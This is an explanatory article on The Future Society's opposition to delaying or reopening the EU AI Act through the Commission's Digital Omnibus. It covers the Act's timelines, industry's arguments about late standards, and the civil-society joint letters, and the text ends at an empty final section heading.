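# The Future Society's opposition to weakening the EU AI Act through the Digital Omnibus

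## The Future Society, the AI Act and the Commission's simplification plan

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages over the following three years. In November 2025, before many of those duties had begun, the European Commission (the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws) put forward the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The part that amends the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026.

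The Future Society (TFS), a nonprofit working on AI governance, had objected to such changes before the Commission proposed any. On 9 July 2025 it joined 42 other organisations and nine individual experts in a letter asking the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act in the name of simplification. Legislators can delay the Act, or "stop the clock" in Brussels jargon, by postponing when its existing duties begin to apply, and can separately reopen it by amending what it requires.

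### The Future Society

TFS is an independent nonprofit that works on both sides of the Atlantic. The Future Society's *Press Room* states its aim as "to align AI through better governance". LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, a copy of the group's entry in the EU's lobbying register as of September 2024, lists four people working part-time on EU affairs, the equivalent of two full-time posts, and gives a Boston address for both the head office and the EU office. The group's 2023 budget was just under €2 million. Five donors gave about €1.9 million that year, including DALHAP Investments (€750,000) and the Future of Life Institute (€365,000), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. TFS declared that it represents no commercial interests, but disclosed that the sponsors of its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, include companies and law firms. Between October 2023 and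 June 2024, its staff had five meetings about the AI Act with members of commissioners' private offices.

Much of TFS's European work concerns the most capable AI models. It commented on drafts of the Code of Practice, which developers of these models can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. In June 2025, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), Amin Oueslati of TFS and Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, accused the Commission of giving a few large American companies privileged access to the drafting. They urged officials to adopt a strong code even if those companies refused to sign. TFS also works on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presented TFS's analysis of which of the Act's duties apply to them.

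TFS staff acknowledge that the Act is incomplete and has flaws. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) found gaps in how it handles agents, such as a "stop button" requirement that makes little sense for a system whose actions nobody can undo. They proposed addressing these gaps through technical standards and official guidance, without changing the text of the law.

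### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The European Commission considers that most pose little or none. The Act bans the riskiest practices, and the Commission's *AI Act* page lists these as including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of internet or CCTV images to build facial recognition databases. The Act originally had eight such bans, and the AI Omnibus added a ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

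High-risk systems are at the centre of the dispute. The Act allows people to sell and use them, but under its strictest duties short of a ban. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or access to credit. Software for sorting CVs or scoring exams falls into this group. A system can also be high-risk because of its role in a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a component of a surgical robot. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements that include data governance, accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

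The Act states these requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes these standards as operational rules set by European standardisation bodies. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. It may comply by other means, but it must then work out for itself what "robust" or "accurate" means for its product and persuade a regulator that its reading is correct. When the standards ran late, companies therefore had a practical argument for postponing the duties too.

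Article 50 sets separate transparency duties for certain systems, whether or not they are high-risk. For example, providers must let people know that they are dealing with a chatbot and mark AI-generated content as such.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the data used to train it. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", have additional duties. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* lists evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises GPAI providers.

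The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* set out the original dates as follows.

| Part of the Act | Original date of application |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (the first eight) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for GPAI models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems, by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

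The GPAI obligations took effect before they could be fully enforced. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, the Commission could fine providers only from August 2026, and providers had until 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

### The statement of January 2024

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached an informal deal on the Act on 9 December 2023. On 30 January 2024, TFS publicly appealed to both institutions to approve the text. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

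The Future Society (TFS) supported the AI Act's approval first because the law would protect citizens. *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) cited the bans on manipulative systems and social scoring, and the oversight of high-risk applications. TFS argued that if the deal fell through, Europeans would go without these safeguards for at least two more years, the time it would take to pass a new law.

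TFS also praised the GPAI chapter for matching obligations to risk, requiring documentation from all providers but rigorous testing only from those whose models pose systemic risks. It noted that the strict rules for very large models applied to a handful of companies at the time, and it expected the Act to give everyone else legal certainty. A small firm building on another company's model would know the provider's obligations and could use official guidance and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. TFS argued that passing the law now was better for business than "prolonged ambiguity", and ended its statement by calling for "no further delay".

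In January 2024, TFS was asking legislators to adopt the AI Act. Eighteen months later, it was asking the Commission to leave the law and its dates unchanged. Its argument against delay applies to both requests. If delay is harmful because it leaves people unprotected and firms unsure of their obligations, then postponing the duties in an adopted law does some of the same harm as failing to adopt it.

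TFS wrote in the statement that European industry groups, along with small businesses, civil society and academics, "overwhelmingly favor" the Act. Whether or not that was true in early 2024, it was harder to defend by the summer of 2025, when a good part of European industry was asking for a pause.

### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

The push for simplification began within weeks of the Act's entry into force. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness requested by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Draghi called the ambitions behind the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, praiseworthy, but he worried about their "complexity and the risk of overlaps and inconsistencies", as quoted in heise online's *Draghi competition report*. He recommended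 simplifying the GDPR and removing its overlaps with the AI Act, as quoted in IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. A year later he went further and supported a pause.

The European Commission set out its simplification programme on 12 February 2025 in a policy paper, *A simpler and faster Europe* (2025). Its accompanying factsheet, *Making Europe simpler and faster* (2025), set a target of cutting companies' administrative costs by at least 25%, or €37.5 billion a year, by the end of the Commission's term. It also announced at least five "omnibus" proposals for 2025, each a single bill amending several laws. One would deal with digital rules, and Lazaro Cabrera (2025) pointed out in *Europe’s Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* that, according to a footnote in the policy paper, it could cover the AI Act.

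Lazaro Cabrera, who works on AI policy at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, saw mixed signals in the months that followed. The Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, a companion law on compensation for damage caused by AI that TFS had registered to lobby on. But its AI Continent Action Plan promised companies a help desk and did not mention changing the Act. She was most troubled by the precedent of the first omnibus, on corporate sustainability rules. The Commission had presented it as a way to reduce overlapping obligations, but in her judgement it ended as "full-scale deregulation", drawn up with little consultation outside industry.

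The sustainability omnibus also provided a model for delaying the AI Act. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had made digital simplification a priority. In April it held a round table with Commission officials and industry groups, and it later gathered written suggestions. Its summary, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), included the idea of reusing the sustainability package's "stop-the-clock" for technology laws, including the AI Act, "if compliance tools like standards are not available". The Polish government passed this on as a suggestion from stakeholders, for further analysis. All thirteen organisations it named as round-table participants were business or industry associations. One was the European Digital SME Alliance, whose support for the Act TFS had cited in January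 2024.

Ministers took up the summary in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 June 2025* (2025) lists it under "any other business", so there was nothing to vote on. The Polish state secretary, Dariusz Standerski, nonetheless promoted a stop-the-clock for parts of the Act at the session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that the Czech deputy minister proposed a two-year delay for some provisions that did not yet apply, and that Germany's digital minister was open to later deadlines because the standards were late. Most governments said nothing. Bertuzzi (2025) explained in *EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital rules* that they had not had time to settle a position.

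Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, warned the ministers that merely discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules. But she would not rule out "postponing parts of the AI Act" if the standards came late, heise online reported.

On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European firms published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for both high-risk systems and GPAI models, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported. In January 2024, TFS had warned of a two-year gap in protection. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* named Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML among the companies seeking a delay.

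The Commission replied the next day, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that "there is no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. Foo (2025) reported the denial for Reuters in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*. The European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) shows that Regnier's full response was more equivocal. He correctly said that the deadlines were set in a law that Parliament and the Council had adopted and that the Commission had to enforce. But the Commission can propose changes to a law, and in the same answer he mentioned a simplification omnibus due later in the year. When a reporter asked whether Virkkunen would decide on a stop-the-clock the following month, as she had reportedly told *Politico*, Regnier did not deny it. A delay still seemed possible, and the joint letter that TFS signed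 followed five days later.

The GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August, on schedule. From 16 September to 14 October the Commission ran a call for evidence, a public request for views ahead of a proposal. The European Commission's *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025) quoted Virkkunen as wanting "less paperwork, fewer overlaps and less complex rules". The week the call opened, Draghi called for a pause on the Act's high-risk rules, according to PYMNTS's *Draghi Calls for Pause on Implementing EU’s AI Act* (2025). Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) quoted Commission director Yvo Volman as telling members of Parliament on 22 September that there would be no "overall moratorium", a phrase that left room for a partial one.

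Most respondents to the call supported simplification in general, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Several business representatives wanted later dates for the high-risk rules, while NGOs and individual citizens disputed the need for a delay. Small and medium-sized companies asked for guidance and support tools more than for changes to the law.

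On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus. Its AI part, COM(2025) 836, proposed, among other things, postponing the high-risk duties. According to Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, the Commission said that member states had fallen behind on implementation and companies needed more time. If Parliament and the Council did not agree on a text by 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties in Annex III would start on their original date.

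## What The Future Society opposed, and the arguments on each side

### The letter of 9 July 2025

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), CDT Europe, the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi drafted the letter that TFS signed, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). No separate TFS statement on the omnibus from 2025 has come to light, though one may exist, so the letter is the best available guide to TFS's position that year. TFS backed the letter's demands by signing it, but it is unclear which of the arguments TFS cared about most.

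5Rights Foundation published a copy of the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which the signatories addressed to commissioners Virkkunen, Stéphane Séjourné (industrial strategy) and Valdis Dombrovskis (economy and simplification). There was no proposal yet, so the signatories objected in general terms to "any attempt to delay or re-open the AI Act".

EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) sets out what they wanted instead in four demands. The Commission should implement and enforce the Act in full, stop pursuing deregulation of the Act and other digital laws, and base any proposal on evidence, with an impact assessment and a public consultation. The AI Office should build up the bodies that help govern the Act, above all the Advisory Forum, which is meant to give civil society a formal say in how officials apply the law. More than 30 civil society groups had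 sent the AI Office recommendations on the forum in July 2024, but a year later it still did not exist. Applications to join closed in September 2025, and Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* records that civil society groups later complained again.

The demand for an impact assessment is somewhat at odds with the refusal of any change. It makes most sense as a fallback if the Commission would not leave the Act alone, since it should then at least follow its own procedures.

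### Simplification and deregulation

The signatories welcomed efforts to make the EU's digital laws clearer and more coherent, but objected to weakening legal protections in the name of simplification. They gave no test for telling the two apart. A reasonable one is whether anybody would lose a protection or information that the existing law would have given them. European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a response on behalf of AI startups and smaller firms to the Commission's call for evidence, includes one request that would cause such a loss and one that would not.

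A company that suffers a security incident may have to report it to several regulators under the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS-2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. The forum proposed a single EU gateway, so that one report would satisfy all three laws. If every regulator still received the same information as before, this would simplify reporting without harming anyone. But the laws often use different definitions and deadlines, and the forum also wanted a common definition of "incident". If legislators chose a narrow one, some incidents would go unreported.

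The other request was to drop a registration duty. Article 6(3) of the Act allows a provider to conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it is meant for a sensitive area such as hiring. Under Article 49(2), the provider must still register the system in an EU database. The forum considered this unnecessary. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, wanted to abolish the database. Its *Digital simplification package* (2025) argues that listing these systems alongside high-risk ones gives a false impression of their legal status, that the database could help malicious actors, and that providers must document their reasoning anyway and could show it to a regulator on request.

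But a regulator can request a file only if it knows the system exists. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* points out that without public registration, companies could have avoided key duties "with almost no public trace". The registration does not duplicate a report the public gets elsewhere, so removing it takes information away. By this test, removing it is deregulation, even if the duty is small and the security concern is reasonable. The Commission included the change in its November proposal.

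Complaints about duplication also led to both kinds of remedy. The Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the GDPR already requires an assessment when processing personal data poses high risks. The European AI Forum suggested a single assessment that would meet both sets of requirements. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to replace the Act's assessment with the GDPR's and end the duty to notify the authorities of the result. Yet it acknowledged that the Act's assessment covers the AI system as a whole, while the GDPR's covers only the system's use of personal data. Replacement would therefore lose the wider review, which a combined assessment could keep.

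### Delay and reopening

Legislators can postpone a duty without rewriting it. In ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, business groups asked for only a postponement, in a standalone proposal that Parliament and the Council could adopt quickly, as they had done for the sustainability rules. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, treats the Commission's proposal as close to a mere delay, describing its amendments as confined to sequencing and procedure, with the substantive obligations intact.

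The distinction may not be so clear, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore adds to the exempt group. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that some of the most sensitive systems could remain "permanently outside" the law's reach. The delayed duties might then never protect the people those systems assess.

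Delay also gives critics of the Act time to seek further changes, and some of them said so. The chief executives who asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 suggested that the rules could undergo "further simplification" in the meantime, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of European CEOs call for postponement of EU's AI law* (2025). DIGITALEUROPE made the same connection in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), arguing that with the deadline out of the way, legislators could properly examine whether the Act works and where it needs to improve. The signatories of the July letter against these changes therefore had good grounds for opposing delay and reopening together.

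### Evidence and consultation

The signatories claimed that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was "necessary or effective". On the industry side, the European AI Forum wrote that preparing a high-risk system for compliance can cost tens of thousands of euros, and that founders and engineers in small firms end up doing the paperwork. It gave no source for the figure. Academic critics of the Act include Raposo (2026), whose *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* accused the EU of overregulation and of placing excessive demands on high-risk systems.

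Whether an expensive duty should be removed depends on what it protects and whether a cheaper version would protect it equally well. It is also unclear whether the Act is the main source of the trouble. A white paper by reframe[Tech], a project of the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, identified poor coordination between the Act and other EU laws as the greatest obstacle. The paper drew on only fifteen interviews and a workshop with experts from business, academia and civil society, but its finding fits what small companies said in the call for evidence, where they preferred guidance to legal changes. The finding supports simplification in the signatories' sense more than it supports weaker duties.

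The signatories asked for a comprehensive impact assessment and an inclusive public consultation. The Commission's defenders could reply that it did consult, through a call for evidence that was open to everyone. Euronews (2025) reported that this call built on three earlier ones, which had drawn 718 responses. But the earlier calls concerned a data strategy, the review of the Cybersecurity Act and a plan to promote the use of AI, and none was mainly about whether to postpone the AI Act's duties.

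ECNL, one of the letter's drafters, complained in its *AI Omnibus* that the Commission had neither explained how the changes would affect fundamental rights nor produced clear evidence that they were needed. Officials had also held "reality check" meetings to prepare the package, mostly with companies. The better defence of the Commission is that a full assessment followed by a full legislative procedure might well have run past August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. This argument supports a change of date, but it does not explain why a proposal to drop the registration duty had to be in the same bill.

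### Whether targeted changes spread

The signatories feared that even "targeted changes" would grow in scope. Like Lazaro Cabrera, they cited the sustainability omnibus as a precedent, adding that it had led the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration, to open an inquiry into procedural failings. They also cited the proposals to reopen the GDPR.

Industry's existing list of requested changes was better evidence than a single precedent from another field. A month before the letter, DIGITALEUROPE had asked legislators to stop applying the high-risk rules directly to products such as machinery and medical devices, and to let the Commission add AI requirements to each product's own legislation when necessary. It also wanted to exempt existing GPAI models from the new duties until their developers changed them substantially, end regulators' access to source code, and remove member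 states' power to impose additional obligations. These were only requests, but anyone who reopened the Act could expect to face all of them. After the Commission published its proposal, European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) welcomed it as a first step and noted that it included many of the forum's own requests.

Refusing every amendment also rules out improvements. TFS staff have described gaps in how the Act handles AI agents, which they hoped to close through standards and guidance, but some gaps need legislation. The Good Lobby, a civil society group with concerns about the omnibus, praised its new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images as a response to "a concrete and growing harm". Legislators could not have added the ban without reopening the Act. The signatories were in effect making a political forecast that reopening it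 would do more harm than good. That was a reasonable judgement given who was asking for changes, but it could have turned out wrong.

### The late standards

The signatories also argued that changing course would undermine fundamental rights and legal certainty. If the duties on hiring software start later, people who apply for jobs in the meantime go without the safeguards. Delay also weakens legal certainty, because a company that prepared on time gains nothing over one that waited for the deadline to move. Virkkunen had given ministers a similar warning in June.

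Industry replied that starting on time would create more uncertainty than a delay, because the harmonised standards were not ready. This is the most serious objection to TFS's position, and the facts behind it are solid. The standards were officially due in August 2025. Two months before that, DIGITALEUROPE passed on internal estimates from the drafting committee that the first might not appear until mid-2026 and the full set not before December 2026. These estimates held up reasonably well. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), written by two TFS staff members and a legal scholar, still gave the last quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the standards, after the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

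Companies also need time to apply standards once they have them. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimated in *Making digital regulation work* that this takes at least 12 months. Two of the three have ties to industry: Robert Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association, and Linda Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute. Their figure is still plausible for a firm that has to change its product, documentation and staff training.

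The European DIGITAL SME Alliance presented a delay as a way to make the Act work. Its undated joint letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, reported that only 15 of 45 standards had been published, only one member state had a working regulatory sandbox, and only eight of the 27 had designated their market surveillance authorities. The alliance argued that large companies could pay lawyers to deal with the uncertainty, while small ones had to "guess at compliance" or stop developing products.

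Business groups wanted delays of different lengths and kinds:

| Who asked | Delay requested |
|---|---|
| DIGITALEUROPE, June 2025 | Each high-risk requirement to start 12 months or more after publication of its standard |
| Chief executives, July 2025 | Two years, for both high-risk systems and GPAI models |
| European AI Forum, October 2025 | At least 12 to 24 months for high-risk systems |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance, undated | Until August 2027 at the earliest, and six months after all standards, sandboxes and guidance are ready |

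Missing standards do not make compliance impossible, as DIGITALEUROPE conceded in a footnote. But the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes the incentives to follow harmonised standards as "impractical to ignore" for most firms. TFS's own Amin Oueslati accepted the same logic when he and Nemitz noted that a developer who rejects the Code of Practice for GPAI models must make an extensive effort to show that its alternative is good enough. Without standards, companies lacked an affordable way to be confident that they had complied, which is a real hardship for a small firm.

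Some of industry's proposed remedies were harder to justify than its complaint that standards were missing. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, and a company that follows these is also presumed to comply. DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to delete this power, arguing that the mere possibility of a substitute discourages companies from investing in the standards process. That may be true, but it is odd to object to the lack of standards and also ask for the fallback to be removed.

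Another drawback of tying the start date to the standards is that the duties would never apply if the standards were never finished, and the people who draft the standards could influence when their own employers must comply. The Commission proposed linking the start date to the standards, but with a final deadline. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Parliament and the Council both rejected that proposal and chose fixed dates.

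### Who was responsible for the delay

The signatories had anticipated the argument about standards and called it "especially regrettable", because they thought industry was mainly responsible for the delay. Their source for industry's influence was *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying and also signed the letter.

The report covers JTC 21, the joint committee of two European standards bodies that is drafting the AI standards. It found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the same figure. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe the membership as largely drawn from industry, and say that academics and civil society groups may join but often lack the resources or do not know that they can. Kilian and colleagues,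 whose sympathies are closer to business, also found an imbalance in participation and influence.

None of this shows that industry caused the delay, although a majority on a committee can slow it down. Corporate Europe Observatory's main complaint was about the content of the standards. In the group's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), its researcher Bram Vranken accused large technology companies of favouring "lightweight and difficult-to-enforce rules", which a company could pursue without wanting a delay. According to the European Commission's summary, the group's later complaint to the Ombudsman concerned transparency and inclusiveness.

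There are also more ordinary explanations for the delay. DIGITALEUROPE argued that the Act's requirements reflect European priorities, so the drafters could not simply reuse international standards and often had to start from scratch. The procedure is slow too, because drafts go out for public comment and the committee must then work through the responses. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a calendar that the committee discussed in late 2025 set strict time limits for this stage, which suggests that it had been taking too long. DIGITALEUROPE has an obvious interest in blaming the difficulty of the task, but its account is at least as well supported as the signatories'. It is well established that industry dominated the drafting, but not that it was "mainly responsible" for the delay.

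Even if the accusation were true, it would answer only part of the objection. It would answer large companies that staffed the committee and then cited its lateness as a reason for relief, since they should not profit from a delay they caused. But a startup with nobody on the committee would still face the same missing standards in August 2026. The accusation also would not explain the missing sandboxes and supervisory authorities, which governments were responsible for setting up.

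Nemitz and Oueslati argued in their article on the code that companies often declare a new rule unworkable and then comply with it. Google at first claimed that it could not handle requests under the "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers have repeatedly objected to lower emission limits and then met them. This pattern is a reason to be sceptical of industry's predictions about cost, but a weaker one here because the standards really were late.

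In May 2026, Gardhouse and Oueslati of TFS called for standards that take account of AI agents, "ideally before the relevant obligations come into force", but they did not ask for a delay to make this possible. The Commission could also have given companies guidance sooner by using its power to write common specifications. That would have helped small firms while keeping the original dates, but the signatories of the July letter did not ask for it.

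## The Future Society's allies

### Who signed the July letter

Most of the 42 organisations that signed the letter of 9 July 2025 with TFS defend digital or human rights. 5Rights Foundation's published list includes EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and national digital rights groups such as Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands, Panoptykon in Poland and Digitalcourage in Germany. The best-known human rights groups on it are Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties). Two consumer groups also signed, BEUC and ANEC, the second of which represents consumers in standard-setting.

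Other fields had one or two signatories each. The European Disability Forum, the European Public Service Union, Health Action International and 5Rights, which works on children's rights, all signed. Few research groups did, the clearest example being the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, but eight of the nine individual signatories gave a university affiliation, including the legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Karen Yeung. No company or business association signed.

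The coalition was broad, but its 43 organisations were not all independent of one another. EDRi is a network of more than sixty groups, and several of its members, such as Access Now, epicenter.works and IT-Pol Denmark, signed separately. ECNL, which drafted the letter with EDRi, BEUC and CDT Europe, is also an EDRi member.

TFS seems to have been the only signatory whose European work centres on the most capable AI models, but it shared some of the others' concerns. The signatories complained that industry had too much influence over the Code of Practice for GPAI models, and Corporate Europe Observatory had already complained to the European Ombudsman about a conflict of interest at the AI Office. Amin Oueslati of TFS had made a similar accusation of privileged access in June. The timing also mattered to TFS because the chief executives had requested a two-year pause that covered the GPAI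 duties, which were due to start within a month.

TFS attracted little attention as a signatory. Kroet (2025) named Access Now, CDT Europe and BEUC in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. Stieffatre named only EDRi and BEUC in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

### What the leading allies argued on their own account

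EDRi (2025) responded to the Commission's call for evidence on 14 October, the day it closed. It argued that nobody could know how well the AI Act worked because much of it did not yet apply, so any amendment would be based on guesswork. It said companies and authorities needed clear guidance instead. EDRi thought the Act had "grave loopholes" on policing and migration, but it wanted the rules on biometric surveillance to start on time.

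EDRi gave Hungary and Austria as examples. Hungary's parliament had banned Pride marches and allowed the police to identify protesters with real-time facial recognition, which EDRi considered a breach of the Act. But the Act's prohibitions had applied since February 2025, so Hungary is better evidence of weak enforcement than of the harm a delay would do. Austria is better evidence of that harm. Police there had run facial recognition on footage of protests after the event, without an explicit legal basis according to EDRi, and the Act's restrictions on this practice had not yet taken effect. EDRi also cited a 2023 case in which someone was wrongly imprisoned for two months because of a faulty match.

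In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), Liberties focused on the Act's fundamental rights assessment. It asked the Commission to keep the assessment and the duty to notify the authorities of the result, and to let civil society help write the official template. It mainly argued that the GDPR's assessment differs in form and scope, so completing one should not excuse a company from the other. That argument counts against DIGITALEUROPE's plan to replace the Act's assessment, but not against the European AI Forum's proposal for a combined assessment.

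Both groups were also wary of merging incident reports, though this seems one of the more harmless simplifications. EDRi feared that a single entry point for cybersecurity incidents and data breaches would flood regulators with reports outside their remit. It preferred to connect the existing reporting systems so that companies would not have to duplicate work. Liberties wanted providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to every relevant regulator themselves, rather than rely on regulators to inform each other. EDRi's proposal would give companies much of the benefit of a single entry point, while Liberties' would keep the duplication, which is harder to defend if regulators can reliably share reports.

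In February 2026, BEUC responded to the Commission's actual proposal and was more accommodating. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it partly welcomed new powers for the AI Office to supervise AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same developer, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. BEUC wanted the office to have enough staff and money, and national authorities to keep direct access to companies' information. It rejected the plan to extend small firms' lighter obligations to companies with up to 750 employees, because a mid-sized firm's hiring or credit-scoring system can affect many people.

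BEUC still objected to the delay, but as a fallback it asked that any extension be "unconditional, strictly limited in time, and non-renewable". This was sensible once a delay had been proposed. With a fixed date, companies and consumers would at least know when the protections would begin, which they would not if the date depended on the standards, as the Commission proposed.

Liberties and BEUC both repeated the July letter's claim that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards, but neither added new evidence. BEUC cited the letter itself as its source.

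In *EU: Digital omnibus proposals will tear apart accountability on digital rights*, Amnesty International made the broader accusation that the EU was shifting power from individual protections to "corporate impunity" before some of the laws had taken effect.

### The later joint letters

TFS did not sign any of the five main joint letters that followed. EDRi and ECNL signed all of them, while the other two drafters of the July letter signed some:

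| Date | Main demand | Signatories | TFS | BEUC | CDT Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Governments should appoint authorities and pass national laws | 31 organisations | No | No | Yes |
| November 2025 | Halt the reopening of the GDPR, privacy rules and AI Act | 133 organisations | No | No | Yes |
| February 2026 | Keep the registration duty | 60 organisations and individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
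| 8 April 2026 | Keep AI in regulated products under the Act | 32 organisations, 2 individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15 April 2026 | Reject the AI Omnibus | 41 organisations | No | No | No |

The September letter, which epicenter.works published as *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, addressed a problem that the July signatories had largely overlooked. The deadline for member states to designate their supervisory authorities had passed, and almost none had met its obligations. The September signatories blamed governments but also, plausibly, the Commission, because talk of a delay made governments reluctant to do work that might be wasted. In making this complaint, some of the Act's strongest defenders agreed with industry that the authorities were not ready.

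The appeal of 13 November, six days before the Commission's proposal, had the widest support. ENAR's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025) listed 127 signatories, and the final list in EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025) has 133. The signatories include the Austrian Trade Union Federation, the privacy group noyb and several environmental organisations. The appeal covered the AI Act, but much of it was about the GDPR and the rules that restrict tracking on people's phones and computers.

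The February letter had the narrowest aim, which was to keep the duty to register systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk rules. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* cites the Commission's estimate that registering takes at most 2.5 hours on average and costs a company about €100. The signatories argued that dropping the duty would save companies only this much, while regulators would lose track of how many providers exempt themselves and whether one country has thousands of exemptions and another only a handful. BEUC added that more than 100 organisations had criticised the self-exemption as a loophole in 2023, and that legislators had included registration as a minimum safeguard against its abuse.

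The Commission's estimate largely disposes of the argument about cost, though not of DIGITALEUROPE's other objections to the database.

By April 2026, Parliament and the Council had adopted their negotiating positions, and the dispute had grown to include Parliament's proposal to remove Section A of Annex I. That section lists the product laws that bring AI in goods such as medical devices and toys directly under the Act's high-risk rules. The *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the European hospital federation HOPE and others, argued that removing it would complicate the law, since legislators would have to put AI requirements back into about twelve separate product laws. The other signatories included European doctors' and consumer groups and the certification bodies TIC Council and TÜV Verband. Certifiers earn money from product testing, so they had a commercial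 interest as well as expertise.

This was good evidence for the July signatories' fear that targeted changes would spread. In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE had asked for much the same treatment of regulated products, and by the following spring Parliament had adopted that position.

The April letters opposed the omnibus in two different ways. The 8 April letter asked legislators to correct a particular change. A week later, EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026), signed by 41 organisations, asked them to reject the whole bill on grounds of both procedure and substance. The signatories welcomed Parliament's and the Council's decision to restore registration, but objected that providers would no longer have to enter their reason for claiming an exemption. They also objected to new limits on the power of equality and other fundamental rights bodies to request documents directly from companies.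 BEUC and CDT Europe signed only the 8 April letter. EDRi had combined the two approaches in February, when it called for outright rejection and, failing that, for "crucial improvements".

Other groups asked for even less. In Eurochild's *Joint Letter EP Digital Omnibus on AI February 2026* (2026), children's rights advocates asked Parliament to keep the original dates for systems likely to interact with or affect children. This would have protected pupils from badly tested exam-scoring software, for example, while still allowing the delay for other high-risk systems.

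### What a missing signature means

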